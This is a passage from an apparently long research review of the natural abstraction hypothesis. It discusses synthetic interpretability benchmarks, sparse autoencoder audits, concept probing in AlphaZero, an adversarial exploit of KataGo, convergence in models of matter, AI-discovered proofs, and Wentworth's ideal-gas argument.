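The unsteered student does better than chance because the eight directions are features of ordinary language. The uniform-jump student does nearly as well as the ring student because, after enough tokens in one state, the state can be identified from the text without knowledge of the chain.

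Only the 0.08 gap in R² is evidence that the ring student learned how the states follow one another. Jerpelea checked this by comparing the two students only on tokens before the first switch in each document, where the order of the states is of little use. The students did equally well there, as we would expect if the gap comes from knowing that order. But there was only one student of each kind, so part of the gap could be chance variation between training runs.

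### A false ring and a fainter real one

How similarly the student represents the eight states is separate from its belief about which one is active. To measure the similarity, Jerpelea averaged the activations over all the tokens written in each state and plotted the eight averages along their two leading principal components, the directions in which they differ most. In layers 9 to 11, the averages formed a ring in exactly the right order.

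This ring was misleading, as Jerpelea points out. Just after the chain moves from state 2 to state 3, the activations may still contain a trace of state 2. The average for state 3 would then include a little of states 2 and 4, because the chain can only enter state 3 from one of these neighbours.

A small calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a network represents the eight states at right angles to one another, with no ring, but retains some of the recent text, so that each average is a mixture of 80% its own state and 10% each neighbour. The cosine similarity is then 0.24 between neighbours and below 0.02 between all other pairs, and the two leading components show a perfect ring.

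Jerpelea therefore recalculated the averages using only tokens before the first switch, when there is no earlier state to remember. The ring disappeared from the leading components. To see whether it survived elsewhere, Jerpelea fitted a circle to the averages μᵢ,

μᵢ ≈ u cos(2πi/8) + v sin(2πi/8),

where u and v can be any two directions in the student's activations. At layer 11, the circle explained 38% of the variance between the averages. This is less impressive than it sounds, since a circle with the states in random order would explain 2/7, or 29%, on average. But there are 2,520 ways to arrange eight states on a ring, and the true order fitted best of all of them. For both control students, it ranked somewhere in the middle. Even if layer 11 was the best of the student's 12 layers, the probability of such a result by luck is at most 12/2,520, or about 0.5%.

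Jerpelea suggests that the ring is faint because the hidden state matters little for predicting the text. Each token gives about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the state, which shifts the odds between two states by roughly 5 to 10%. The student uses most of its activations for other features of language, and the eight states may also belong to other structures that arrange them differently.

Leaving out everything after the first switch removes the memory of earlier states but not uncertainty about the current one. A student that has learned the chain should always give the neighbours of the most likely state a little extra probability, in case the state has just changed. If its activations encode this belief state, averaging them would again pull neighbours together. The surviving ring could then be a by-product of the belief state rather than a separate arrangement of the concepts.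 Repeating the analysis on tokens where the optimal observer is almost certain of the current state would help distinguish the two explanations. Both explanations require the student to have learned the chain, which is the more important finding here. Jerpelea did not intervene on the ring, so we don't know whether the student uses it.

The toy result about belief states therefore held in a weaker form, since a linear map still recovered the beliefs but captured only about half of their variance. The planted variables accounted for nearly all the variance in the activations in the five-process toy world, but here they are a small part of what the student represents. A researcher who counted dimensions or looked only at the leading components would have found no ring and might have wrongly concluded that the order of the states had no effect.

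Much about the design is also artificial. A small language model wrote the text, and the hidden variable changes independently of that text. In real writing, a change of topic or mood usually depends on what the writer has just said.

### Building activations from 16,384 known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made a different part of the problem realistic. SynthSAEBench contains no text and no trained network. It produces artificial activations directly, so that researchers can test whether sparse autoencoders recover the features in them. Each activation takes four steps:

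1. Correlation: draw a random number for each of the 16,384 features, with slight correlations between them, and switch on the features whose numbers exceed a threshold. The thresholds make a few features common (up to 40% of samples) and most of them rare (down to 0.05%).
2. Strength: give each active feature a random strength cᵢ.
3. Hierarchy: arrange 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, each with 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features. A feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog", and at most one of four siblings can be active at a time.
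4. Superposition: give each feature a direction dᵢ in a space of 768 dimensions, and add up the active ones to get the activation a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b, where b is a constant.

About 34 features are active at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the overall size of the activations to those in a layer of Pythia-160M. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with the feature it overlaps most. They estimate that a billion features would overlap this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

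Several patterns known from real language models appeared in this data:

- Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested sets of features with the most general first, found the best features but reconstructed the activations poorly.
- Matching-pursuit autoencoders, which select features one at a time, did the opposite.
- Two other leading designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, performed almost equally well.
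- No autoencoder detected features as well as simple classifiers that had learned from the right answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best autoencoder scored about 0.88 and the classifiers 0.97.
- Autoencoders that kept more features active missed fewer true ones but raised more false alarms.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that results on SynthSAEBench transfer to real models. The agreement is encouraging, but these patterns were already known when they built the benchmark, and they acknowledge that nobody knows the right settings for the number of features, their correlations or their hierarchy. More reassuringly, Matryoshka autoencoders still had the best features, and matching pursuit the best reconstruction, in most of the variations they tried, including a deeper hierarchy.

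But the Matryoshka design doesn't lead on every dataset with planted structure. It was among the three worst designs in the test with common and rare features from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. That data had no hierarchy, which is the structure Matryoshka autoencoders are meant to exploit. Its features also overlapped more. The overlap between N random directions in D dimensions grows roughly as √(ln N / D), so it is about two and a half times as large for the test's 3,200 features in 100 dimensions as for SynthSAEBench. The two teams also scored recovery differently, so we can't tell which of these differences changed the result.

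SynthSAEBench is still artificial in ways that matter for theories of abstraction. Every feature is a single direction by construction. The correlations come from 25 random factors and are typically about 0.05 in size, so no twelve features are related the way the months of the year are. The benchmark can help with the measurement premise, but it can't show which abstractions a network would form, because no network learns anything in it.

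Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, point out that benchmarks like this imitate activations rather than the data that produces them. Their alternative comes from percolation theory, the study of how randomly occupied points on a grid join into clusters. At one critical density, just before an infinite cluster appears, there are clusters of every size, and a cluster ten times as large is about 300 times as rare. They build each cluster link by link, creating a latent variable for the combined group whenever two pieces join. These variables form a tree of categories and subcategories. The value a network has to predict for a point depends on all the groups that contain it.

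Networks trained on this data represented the planted variables in a form that a linear map could decode. An advantage of the design is that the theory fixes the main statistics, so the experimenters have fewer settings to choose. But the inputs are points in an abstract space, which are very different from language.

### Using a planted world to check the measurements

A later paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), used SynthSAEBench to examine SAEBench, the standard suite for judging autoencoders trained on real language models. A high SAEBench score should mean that an autoencoder has found a model's true features, but researchers can check this directly only with planted data. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, scored them on synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests, and calculated how well each test's ranking of the autoencoders matched their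 ranking by similarity to the planted features.

| Test | What a good autoencoder should allow | Rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.49 to 0.87 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Removing one concept without harming related ones | −0.03 |
| Spurious correlation removal | Removing a misleading cue, such as gender when predicting profession | 0.65 |

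These figures are for the usual settings. When spurious correlation removal deleted 500 features instead of the usual ten, its scores had a correlation of −0.64 with true quality, so better autoencoders tended to score worse. Even with ten deleted, a perfect autoencoder that Chanin built from the planted features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

Chanin found similar evidence in a real model by training autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and testing them repeatedly during training. With 500 features removed, their scores on both removal tests fell as training went on, even though their reconstructions improved. The two findings are more convincing together, because the decline in Gemma alone could have meant that autoencoders really get worse with training, and the failure on planted data alone could have been a quirk of the planted world.

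The audit also showed that two tests that passed, sparse probing and interpretability, can't confirm a toy result about the directions in which features point. Both scores depend only on when a feature is active. Chanin shuffled which direction belonged to which feature in an autoencoder for Gemma. This made the autoencoder useless as a guide to feature directions, but its sparse-probing score barely changed (from 0.858 to 0.857) and its interpretability score stayed at 0.790.

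The audit's conclusions depend partly on the planted world. Chanin repeated it in three variants of SynthSAEBench. Among trained autoencoders, the correlation for spurious correlation removal was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more, 0.30 when features were active half as often, and −0.10 when they were active 1.5 times as often. Chanin considers these differences too large to be noise from the choice of tasks. But their size is uncertain, because each variant had only five trained autoencoders, and five items in random order reach a correlation of 0.9 or more about 4% of the time. Chanin could not check the interpretability score against planted features, because those features have no meaning for an AI model to describe.

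Other researchers plant a known rule in a real language model instead. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each copy followed its own hidden decision tree, which used one to four of the ten pieces. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict others.

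When the models gave no explanation or a false one, tools that measure how sensitive the decision is to each piece of information raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing didn't reliably help. Like Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, Zhong and colleagues treat such failures as a lower bound. Their answer key covers only which information determines the decision, and they don't claim that a model contains anything like a decision tree. We can therefore use the experiment to test tools, but not to decide between theories of how a network stores its concepts.

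### A series of increasingly realistic worlds

If a conclusion from a bare toy world fails in a much more realistic one, it is hard to say why, because so much has changed at once. Guala and Mittone advise economists to start with a bare design and make it more concrete step by step, and that would help here too. Experiments already exist at several levels of realism. *LECAT* (2026) falls between Jerpelea's and Sobotka's. It trained a 68-million-parameter model on simple children's stories mixed with statements about two invented categories, for example that "pezzdens" are fast.

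| World | Example | What remains artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Independent hidden processes | The factoring experiment | All of the data |
| Nested categories with realistic frequencies | Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson | No language |
| One hidden variable in model-written text | Jerpelea | The variable ignores the text |
| Invented categories in simple stories | *LECAT* | Simple text, few categories |
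| Invented categories in ordinary training text | Sobotka and colleagues | Repetitive facts in every batch |
| A natural variable with measured statistics | The circle of months | Nothing, but the answer key is incomplete |

These experiments don't yet form a series, because they test different claims on different networks with different measurements. A series would test one claim in increasingly complex settings. For factoring, researchers could start by planting two independent rings of eight states in the same text, which Jerpelea suggests as a next step. A joint belief about both rings has 8 × 8 − 1 = 63 free dimensions, and a factored one has 7 + 7 = 14. Next, they could make one ring's moves depend on the other's, and then let the text influence both. At each step they would keep the student and the measurements the same, and train a control student on uniform jumps.

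They would also have to track how strong the planted signal is. As the surrounding text becomes richer, it can easily drown out a hidden variable, so a verdict could seem to fail only because the signal has become too weak to detect. Varying the steering strength at every step would distinguish a real failure from a weak signal, and so would comparing the student with the optimal observer, as Jerpelea did. A result of 57.7% is much better if the ceiling is 76.2% than if it is 100%. This comparison is impossible with human-written text, because nobody knows the probabilities with which people choose their words.

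The eight states in Jerpelea's experiment had unrelated meanings, so only their order could produce a ring. To compare the effects of order and meaning, Jerpelea proposes using states that already resemble one another, such as colours, in a chain that ignores the resemblance. If the student still arranged them by resemblance, similarity of meaning would matter more than order.

For the last step of the series, Jerpelea proposes to choose a natural variable, perhaps one related to syntax, estimate from a model's training text how it changes from token to token, and predict its geometry in a real model such as OLMo. If the prediction failed there after holding at every earlier step, the change introduced in the last step would be the most likely cause. If factoring failed earlier, at the step where the two rings begin to depend on each other, researchers would know to measure how strongly latent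 variables depend on each other in natural text before applying the result to a large model.

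## What systems stronger than people show about their concepts

The range premise is that a regularity continues past human ability. AI systems already exceed people in some domains, so researchers can examine whether these systems have the concepts people use, whether they also have concepts people lack, and, if so, whether people can learn them. A chess program might beat everyone with ordinary human concepts and faster calculation, or it might have all the human concepts plus others that nobody can follow.

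### Human concepts in a self-taught chess program

AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position, estimates who will win and gives each possible move a probability. A search procedure then tries out sequences of moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Together, the network and the search play far better than any person.

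In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's neural network. They defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position, such as a rule that gives 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of their rules came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with hand-written formulas for features like king safety and piece mobility. They wrote another 116 themselves, for features such as forks and pins.

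For each concept c, they fitted a linear probe,

ĉ = w·z + b,

where z is the list of 16,384 activations in one layer, and w and b are fitted constants. A penalty kept most of the entries of w at zero, so the probe could use only a small share of the activations. They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, tested them on other positions, and repeated this for all 20 layers and at many points in training. As controls, they also fitted probes to the raw board and to random numbers.

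Probes could predict many concepts much better from AlphaZero's activations than from the board. After 64,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps, a probe on activations from the tenth layer onward accounted for more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall score. Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Many concepts began to be detectable after about 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave very similar results.

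Other concepts were hard or impossible to read out, including the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. A disproportionate share of these concepts involved pawns. AlphaZero may not have them, or the method may have missed them. There are usually more pawns than other pieces on the board, so a probe may need more activations to read out a pawn concept than the penalty allows.

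McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score made its largest errors. Among these, White could capture Black's queen in all 12 positions where the probe rated White too highly. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for such captures because Stockfish's search plays out exchanges before applying it. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network does need to account for them. The network had something close to the human-designed concept, adapted to AlphaZero's search.

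A probe can't show that AlphaZero uses a concept, or even that the network represents that concept rather than something that usually accompanies it. McGrath and colleagues explain why changing the position is a difficult way to test this. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, for example, moving the queen to safety also puts the king in check, so two concepts change at once.

Still, this is better evidence for universality than similar findings in language models, which may have human concepts because they learned from human text. AlphaZero trained without human games, so the overlap must come from chess itself or from what makes a concept useful for playing it. But chess is close to a toy world, because people wrote its rules and know them completely. The result therefore supports the range premise but provides little evidence about the data premise. AlphaZero's superhuman strength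 also comes partly from search, so the network's concepts may be no better than a grandmaster's.

### Concepts that are missing from human games

McGrath and colleagues could find mostly concepts that someone had already written down. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new ones. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, so any concept behind the difference had probably appeared late in training.

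In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction v in the network's activations, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t,

where zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and of an inferior one. In words: the concept is something that the preferred line has at least as much of at every step. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

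The researchers checked the method on known strategic themes. When they pushed AlphaZero's activations along the direction for a theme, it solved more puzzles on that theme. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because it shows that the direction influences which moves the network chooses.

Most of the directions they found were not useful new concepts, so they applied two filters:

1. Teachability: they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the right move in less than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on examples of the concept and tested it on new ones. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
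2. Novelty: they recorded AlphaZero's activations for 17,184 positions from its own games and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 passed both filters.

The novelty filter is an indirect test, because it compares how AlphaZero represents two sets of positions and doesn't measure what people know. Grandmasters may know an idea that rarely appears in their games because their opponents prevent it. Showing the concepts to strong players was therefore important.

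Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The percentages that Schut and colleagues report correspond to these counts:

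| Player | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Overall, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but the fourth by only one puzzle. Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group that solved the second set without studying AlphaZero's solutions to the first, so the second set may have been easier, or the players may have become used to AlphaZero's style without learning the particular concepts. The experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero did include a comparison, and that version learned much more from examples of a concept than from random positions.

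In one of the puzzles, White moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance and then retreats it, a trick grandmasters know well. The reason for using it here may be new. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king enough for White to give up the queen several moves later for long-term pressure. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. A grandmaster who studied another concept, giving up material for space, found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a different one afterwards.

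Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in how much weight it gives to familiar concepts in a particular position. It gives less weight to material and more to space and active pieces, and it more readily breaks rules of thumb such as securing the king early. They count new ways of using existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge, which is reasonable if the aim is to improve human play. But the natural abstraction hypothesis is about which concepts a system has. A program that has our concepts and weighs them differently is much less alien than one with concepts we lack, and this study doesn't establish which description fits AlphaZero.

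The experiment also can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction, and the teachability filter discarded any concept that an earlier version of the same network couldn't learn from examples. The discarded concepts may well have included the hardest ones for people to learn.

### A misjudged shape in Go

A system can be far stronger than people and still have a faulty version of a basic concept. Schut and colleagues mention research suggesting that programs like AlphaZero may be vulnerable to adversarial changes. The best-known example comes from the board game Go, where players capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, so they must constantly judge which groups are safe.

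In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed that KataGo, a program much stronger than any human player, treats a large group that forms a closed loop as safe even when the opponent is about to capture it. KataGo predicts a win until it is too late. A program trained to exploit KataGo won more than 97% of its games against it. Other leading Go programs made the same mistake, so several strong systems shared a wrong concept.

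The error has also been hard to remove. A year later, some of the same researchers tested three defences, including extra training on such positions and a different network design. These helped against known attacks, but newly trained opponents could still beat every version.

KataGo must have something close to the human concept of a safe group, or it couldn't play so well. But its version gives the wrong answer for a group that forms a loop, a shape that rarely occurs in normal games. Human players can recognise that the looped group is in danger, so a system that is stronger than people overall can still be worse at a particular concept. If researchers fitted a probe for group safety and tested it on ordinary positions, as McGrath and colleagues did for chess, they would probably conclude that KataGo has the concept. Toy experiments have the same problem when researchers test a network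 only on data like its training data.

### Vision networks and human judgement

*Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (Li, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) compared over 200 vision networks with people and macaques. The people were US adults, US children and members of the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of Bolivia. In each of three tasks, participants had to pick the picture that matched a sample. The first task depended on similarity in appearance and meaning, the second on the regularity of shapes, and the third on relations.

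As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' choices differed more from those of human adults, and so did the macaques'. Yet the networks' internal similarity patterns shared structure with those of all the human groups. Human-like structure inside a network is therefore not enough to predict human-like decisions, which fits the evidence from chess.

How closely a network resembled people depended on its size, design and training, and on whether it had learned from language. So there is no simple answer to whether stronger vision models become more like people. These networks were not superhuman at the tasks, so the study doesn't show what happens to the similarity beyond human ability.

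### Whether models of matter converge

Chemists and physicists use neural networks called interatomic potentials to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on each atom. No person could make these predictions by intuition. But the networks learn from simulations based on quantum mechanics, a theory that people developed, so they surpass us in speed and range more than in understanding.

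Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some models took three-dimensional coordinates as input, and others took text strings that describe a molecule. The researchers recorded each model's last hidden layer and scored how similar the models were, mainly by comparing which inputs lay close together in each. The more accurately a model predicted the energy of materials, the more it resembled the best model, which has 1.4 billion parameters. String-based and coordinate-based models also resembled each other more than language and vision models do.

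The convergence may partly reflect shared training data. On familiar materials, models trained on the same data were more alike than models with the same design, and the accurate models had often trained on some of the same data as the best model. But within model families, too, larger and more accurate versions were closer to the best model. An earlier abstract of *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, which covered 49 models, reported only "some hint" of convergence.

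The models behaved differently on unfamiliar structures. Edamadaka and colleagues gave large, complex molecules to models trained on materials, and nearly all of the models predicted poorly but represented the molecules in much the same way. Their representations were similar because the models were all missing the same information. The remaining differences between them depended more on the models' design than on their training data.

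This is a reason to be cautious about the range premise. A system that goes beyond what people know will often meet cases unlike its training data. If it behaves like these models, its concepts in those cases will depend heavily on its own inductive bias, and its agreement with other systems won't be evidence that it is right.

Two other studies compared interatomic potentials with one another and reached apparently opposite conclusions. Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, put seven models into a common format by describing each atom by how similar it was to 100 reference atoms. In this format, the models had a similar overall layout, in which chemical families such as the halogens formed clusters. A network with random weights showed no such clusters, so training must have produced them.

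The details matched less well. No two models shared more than 38% of their neighbours, and models with built-in rotational symmetry shared almost none with those that lacked it. The models also represented the difference between two crystal forms of titanium dioxide in different ways. The directions from one form to the other had cosine similarities of only 0.14 to 0.47 with the direction in the reference model.

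Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* that four such models represent chemistry in distinct ways. They used linear maps to predict one model's features from another's. The average error was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always predicting the average. The error fell to 0.37 when they fitted a separate map for each small neighbourhood of atoms. They point out that the training task does little to constrain the features, because a model could store the energy in a single feature and fill the others with unrelated information.

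Squaring these errors gives the share of the variance that a map misses, which is about 44% for the single maps and 14% for the local ones. A single linear map can therefore typically recover more than half of one model's information from another, and a map that varies from place to place can recover considerably more.

The disagreement is partly about how much similarity counts as convergence. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make this point about vision and language models, where the same pair can pass a weak test of similarity and fail a strong one. The materials models pass weak tests, such as whether they group the elements into similar families, but do much worse on stricter ones.

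Even the agreement on weak tests may be less impressive than it looks. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026) points out that two of these models receive each atom's atomic number as an input. Both may place all oxygen atoms close together only because the input identifies them as oxygen. Comparing only atoms of the same element would be a better test of whether the models have learned the same chemistry.

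These studies give a partial answer to the question about human concepts, since the models' layouts reflect the periodic table. They didn't look for new concepts or try to teach any to chemists. Astronomers may be able to examine the first question more thoroughly. In *The Platonic Universe*, Duraphe, Smith and colleagues found that astronomy models generally become more alike as they grow. In a later version of the study, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues propose comparing such models with the physical quantities astronomers use to describe galaxies. The comparison would show whether the models agree on known physics or on something else.

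### Ideas in AI proofs

In mathematics, researchers can judge new ideas by reading them. The Jacobian conjecture says that if a polynomial map is reversible near every point, it is reversible as a whole. Such a map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. In July 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's model Fable 5 to find a counterexample with three variables, according to Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx*.

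Anyone who knows basic calculus can check the counterexample. It sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse, but a short calculation shows that it is reversible near every point. Yet Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it looks "like a massive miracle" in this form. For a map of this size, any of 1,329 coefficients could have spoiled the result by being nonzero, and all of them are zero.

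Within days, mathematicians had found a geometric explanation, which Tao set out in more elementary terms. It starts with multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, L₁L₂L₃, so it can arise in three ways:

L₁ × (L₂L₃), L₂ × (L₁L₃) and L₃ × (L₁L₂).

If you know only the cubic, you can't tell which pair it came from, so the map is not reversible as a whole. But if you already know roughly what the pair was, and its two members have no root in common, you can tell which root of the cubic belongs to the linear expression and recover the pair exactly. So the map is reversible near every such pair.

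The conjecture is about maps on ordinary three-dimensional space, but these pairs form a more complicated space. If the cubics are restricted in the right way, the remaining pairs can be relabelled with three ordinary coordinates. Tao could verify this by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

Mathematicians already knew all the ingredients of this explanation, but the way they fit together was new. This resembles AlphaZero's unusual use of familiar chess concepts. But people worked out the explanation afterwards by studying the counterexample, and nobody reported looking at the model's activations, so we can't tell whether Fable found the map by thinking about products of polynomials or in some other way.

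The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October 2026 contains a more novel object, a new kind of code. Codes here are ways of writing information redundantly so that a few spot checks can catch errors. The conjecture is that certain systems of constraints are hard to solve even approximately. Earlier attempts to prove it relied on two known codes and got stuck. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that the AI discovered a code based on trees that gets around the limitations of the old ones.

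People have learned this idea, but it took more work. Aaronson reports in *Podcast about the Topic* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof with several leading experts and with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. About a month after the release, Moshkovitz was explaining the construction to other researchers. A three-hour recorded talk didn't cover the full analysis of why the proof works, and experts were writing versions they hoped would be easier to follow than the AI's.

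Other results suggest that people can use such ideas as well as follow them. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians soon built a further counterexample directly inspired by it, and Aaronson (2026) notes that they did almost all the work themselves. Some of the new objects are also easy to explain. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes one from a later batch of OpenAI results as a "simple, easy-to-describe" group.

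These cases are weaker evidence than AlphaZero that a system develops human concepts by itself, because language models learn from human mathematics. They are better evidence that people can learn new ideas from systems that solve problems people couldn't. Even so, mathematicians choose which proofs to study and discuss, and they prefer those that contain an idea they can explain. A computer can also verify a proof that nobody understands.

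Researchers could track this by recording how long experts take to explain each important AI proof in their own terms, including proofs they give up on. Experts took days for the Jacobian counterexample and at least several weeks for the Unique Games proof. If this time kept growing for proofs of similar length, it would suggest that AI systems' ideas were moving further from ours.

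## Whether the world alone fixes the abstractions of a superhuman system

Chess programs and AI-written proofs are evidence about existing systems, so researchers need a separate argument for why the concepts of a system nobody has built should resemble ours. John Wentworth argues that the physical world determines which summaries are useful, so any sufficiently capable mind ends up with them. If he is right, the learner and range premises hardly matter. Researchers would only have to show that natural data have the same structure as the toy world, and the result would apply to every sufficiently capable learner.

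### The ideal-gas argument

Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, uses a gas in a closed box as the main example. The argument has four steps:

1. No observer knows the exact position and velocity of every molecule.
2. Each collision magnifies this uncertainty, so what an observer knows about the starting state soon becomes useless for predicting the motion.
3. A few quantities are exceptions because collisions don't change them: the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box.
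4. The best possible prediction therefore depends only on these three quantities, and it is the same for a person, an alien or a superintelligence.

Billiard balls show how quickly the uncertainty grows. Place balls of radius R in a line, a distance L apart, and shoot the first along the line with a small error Δθ in its angle. It hits the next ball off-centre by about LΔθ, which sends that ball off with an error of about

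(L / 2R) Δθ.

If R is 3 cm and L is 30 cm, each collision multiplies the error by five, so an error of 0.001 degrees grows to about 3 degrees after five collisions. The information about the starting state still exists, because the motion is reversible in principle, but it ends up in details too fine for anyone to measure.

In *Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, Wentworth describes the same effect without any physics. Suppose we build a function from a million bits to one by flipping a coin to set the output for each possible input. If you know all but 50 of the input bits, 2⁵⁰ inputs remain possible and about half of them give a 1, so you know less than a quadrillionth of a bit about the output. Almost all functions behave like this, but a majority vote doesn't. If you know all but 50 of a million random votes, you know the winner about 96% of the time. The energy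 of a gas is like the vote because it is a sum over all the molecules, so a few unknown ones hardly affect it. Natural abstractions would then be the unusual quantities that don't depend on every detail.

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem extends the idea beyond gases. Information that travels far in space or time must be approximately conserved. It must also be redundant, like the energy of the gas, which can be estimated from any small region.

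The four steps concern the best possible predictions. To draw conclusions about a superhuman system's concepts, we also have to assume that the system stores these summaries as concepts, and that trees, markets and people behave enough like a gas for the steps to apply to them.

### Finer sensors, more memory and shorter horizons

Finer sensors extend predictions very little. On the billiard table, aiming a thousand times more precisely delays the same error by only about four collisions. *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?* considers a more extreme case. A forecaster knows the position and velocity of every atom in a one-metre box of argon, except that one atom's position may be off by an angstrom (a ten-billionth of a metre). The question is whether the forecaster can predict which half of the box will contain more atoms 20 seconds later.

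The halves will typically differ by almost a trillion atoms out of 6 × 10²³. The person who posed the question expects the forecaster to do no better than 51%. Another forum user expects more than 99.999%, because some structure should survive among so many atoms. A rough calculation supports the lower estimate. In simulations of colliding balls, small errors grow by a factor of at least e (about 2.7) in the time a ball needs to cross the box. For this gas that is about 1/400 of a second, so an error of one angstrom would grow to a metre in less than a tenth of a second. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) concludes more generally that no intelligence could reliably make some predictions, probably including some about human brains.

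More computing power could make a bigger difference. The Wolfram Institute's *Computational Foundations for the Second Law of Thermodynamics* attributes the apparent randomness of a gas to the limited computing power of observers like us, and suggests that other observers might see it differently. Computation can't supply digits that nobody measured, so it doesn't help the forecaster. But sometimes the information is available and just hard to extract. An encrypted message looks like noise to anyone without the key, but a system that could break the code could read the message and form concepts about its contents.

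Extra memory can also remove the need for abstractions. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay against the hypothesis, illustrates this with a game on a 6 × 6 grid of black and white squares. An agent moves a cursor, can flip the colour of the square under it, and scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. With enough memory, it could store a separate rule for each square and colour, 72 in all. A shorter program needs only four rules, but it also needs the concepts "top half" and "bottom half".

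Wentworth replied to the essay that a system can always reason without abstractions, but only with enormously more computation or data, perhaps exponentially more. Reasoning that is both efficient and correct should therefore rely on natural abstractions. Even in the game, the number of separate rules grows quickly, reaching two million for a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 squares, while the shorter program still has four. The reply is convincing for anything as detailed as the physical world, which no system could store piece by piece. It is weaker for small sets of facts, such as the invented category tree that larger language models used less.

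A shorter prediction horizon requires a different summary. The paths of single molecules help with predictions over a few billionths of a second. Sound waves and draughts last much longer, so predicting the next hundredth of a second requires the pressure in each part of the box. Energy, volume and the number of molecules are enough only after the waves and draughts have died down. A machine that acts within microseconds may therefore track quantities that people have no use for. Which quantities matter depends on the horizon an observer cares about as well as on the physics.

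### Other goals and other senses

*Abstractions are not Natural* has a second version of the game, in which an agent scores for white squares on the rim and black squares in the middle. This agent has the same senses and memory as the first but needs the concepts "rim" and "middle" instead of concepts for the two halves.

Goals have less influence in the gas, because they can only select from the information that survives. Someone who cares only about where one particular molecule will be in an hour can't predict that from anything they could measure now, so their unusual goal gives them no reason to track anything unusual.

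The grid has no such structure. Its squares start out random and don't affect one another, so no way of grouping them is better for prediction than any other. Only the agents' goals distinguish the halves from the rim. One commenter on the essay adds that if both agents played on the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves.

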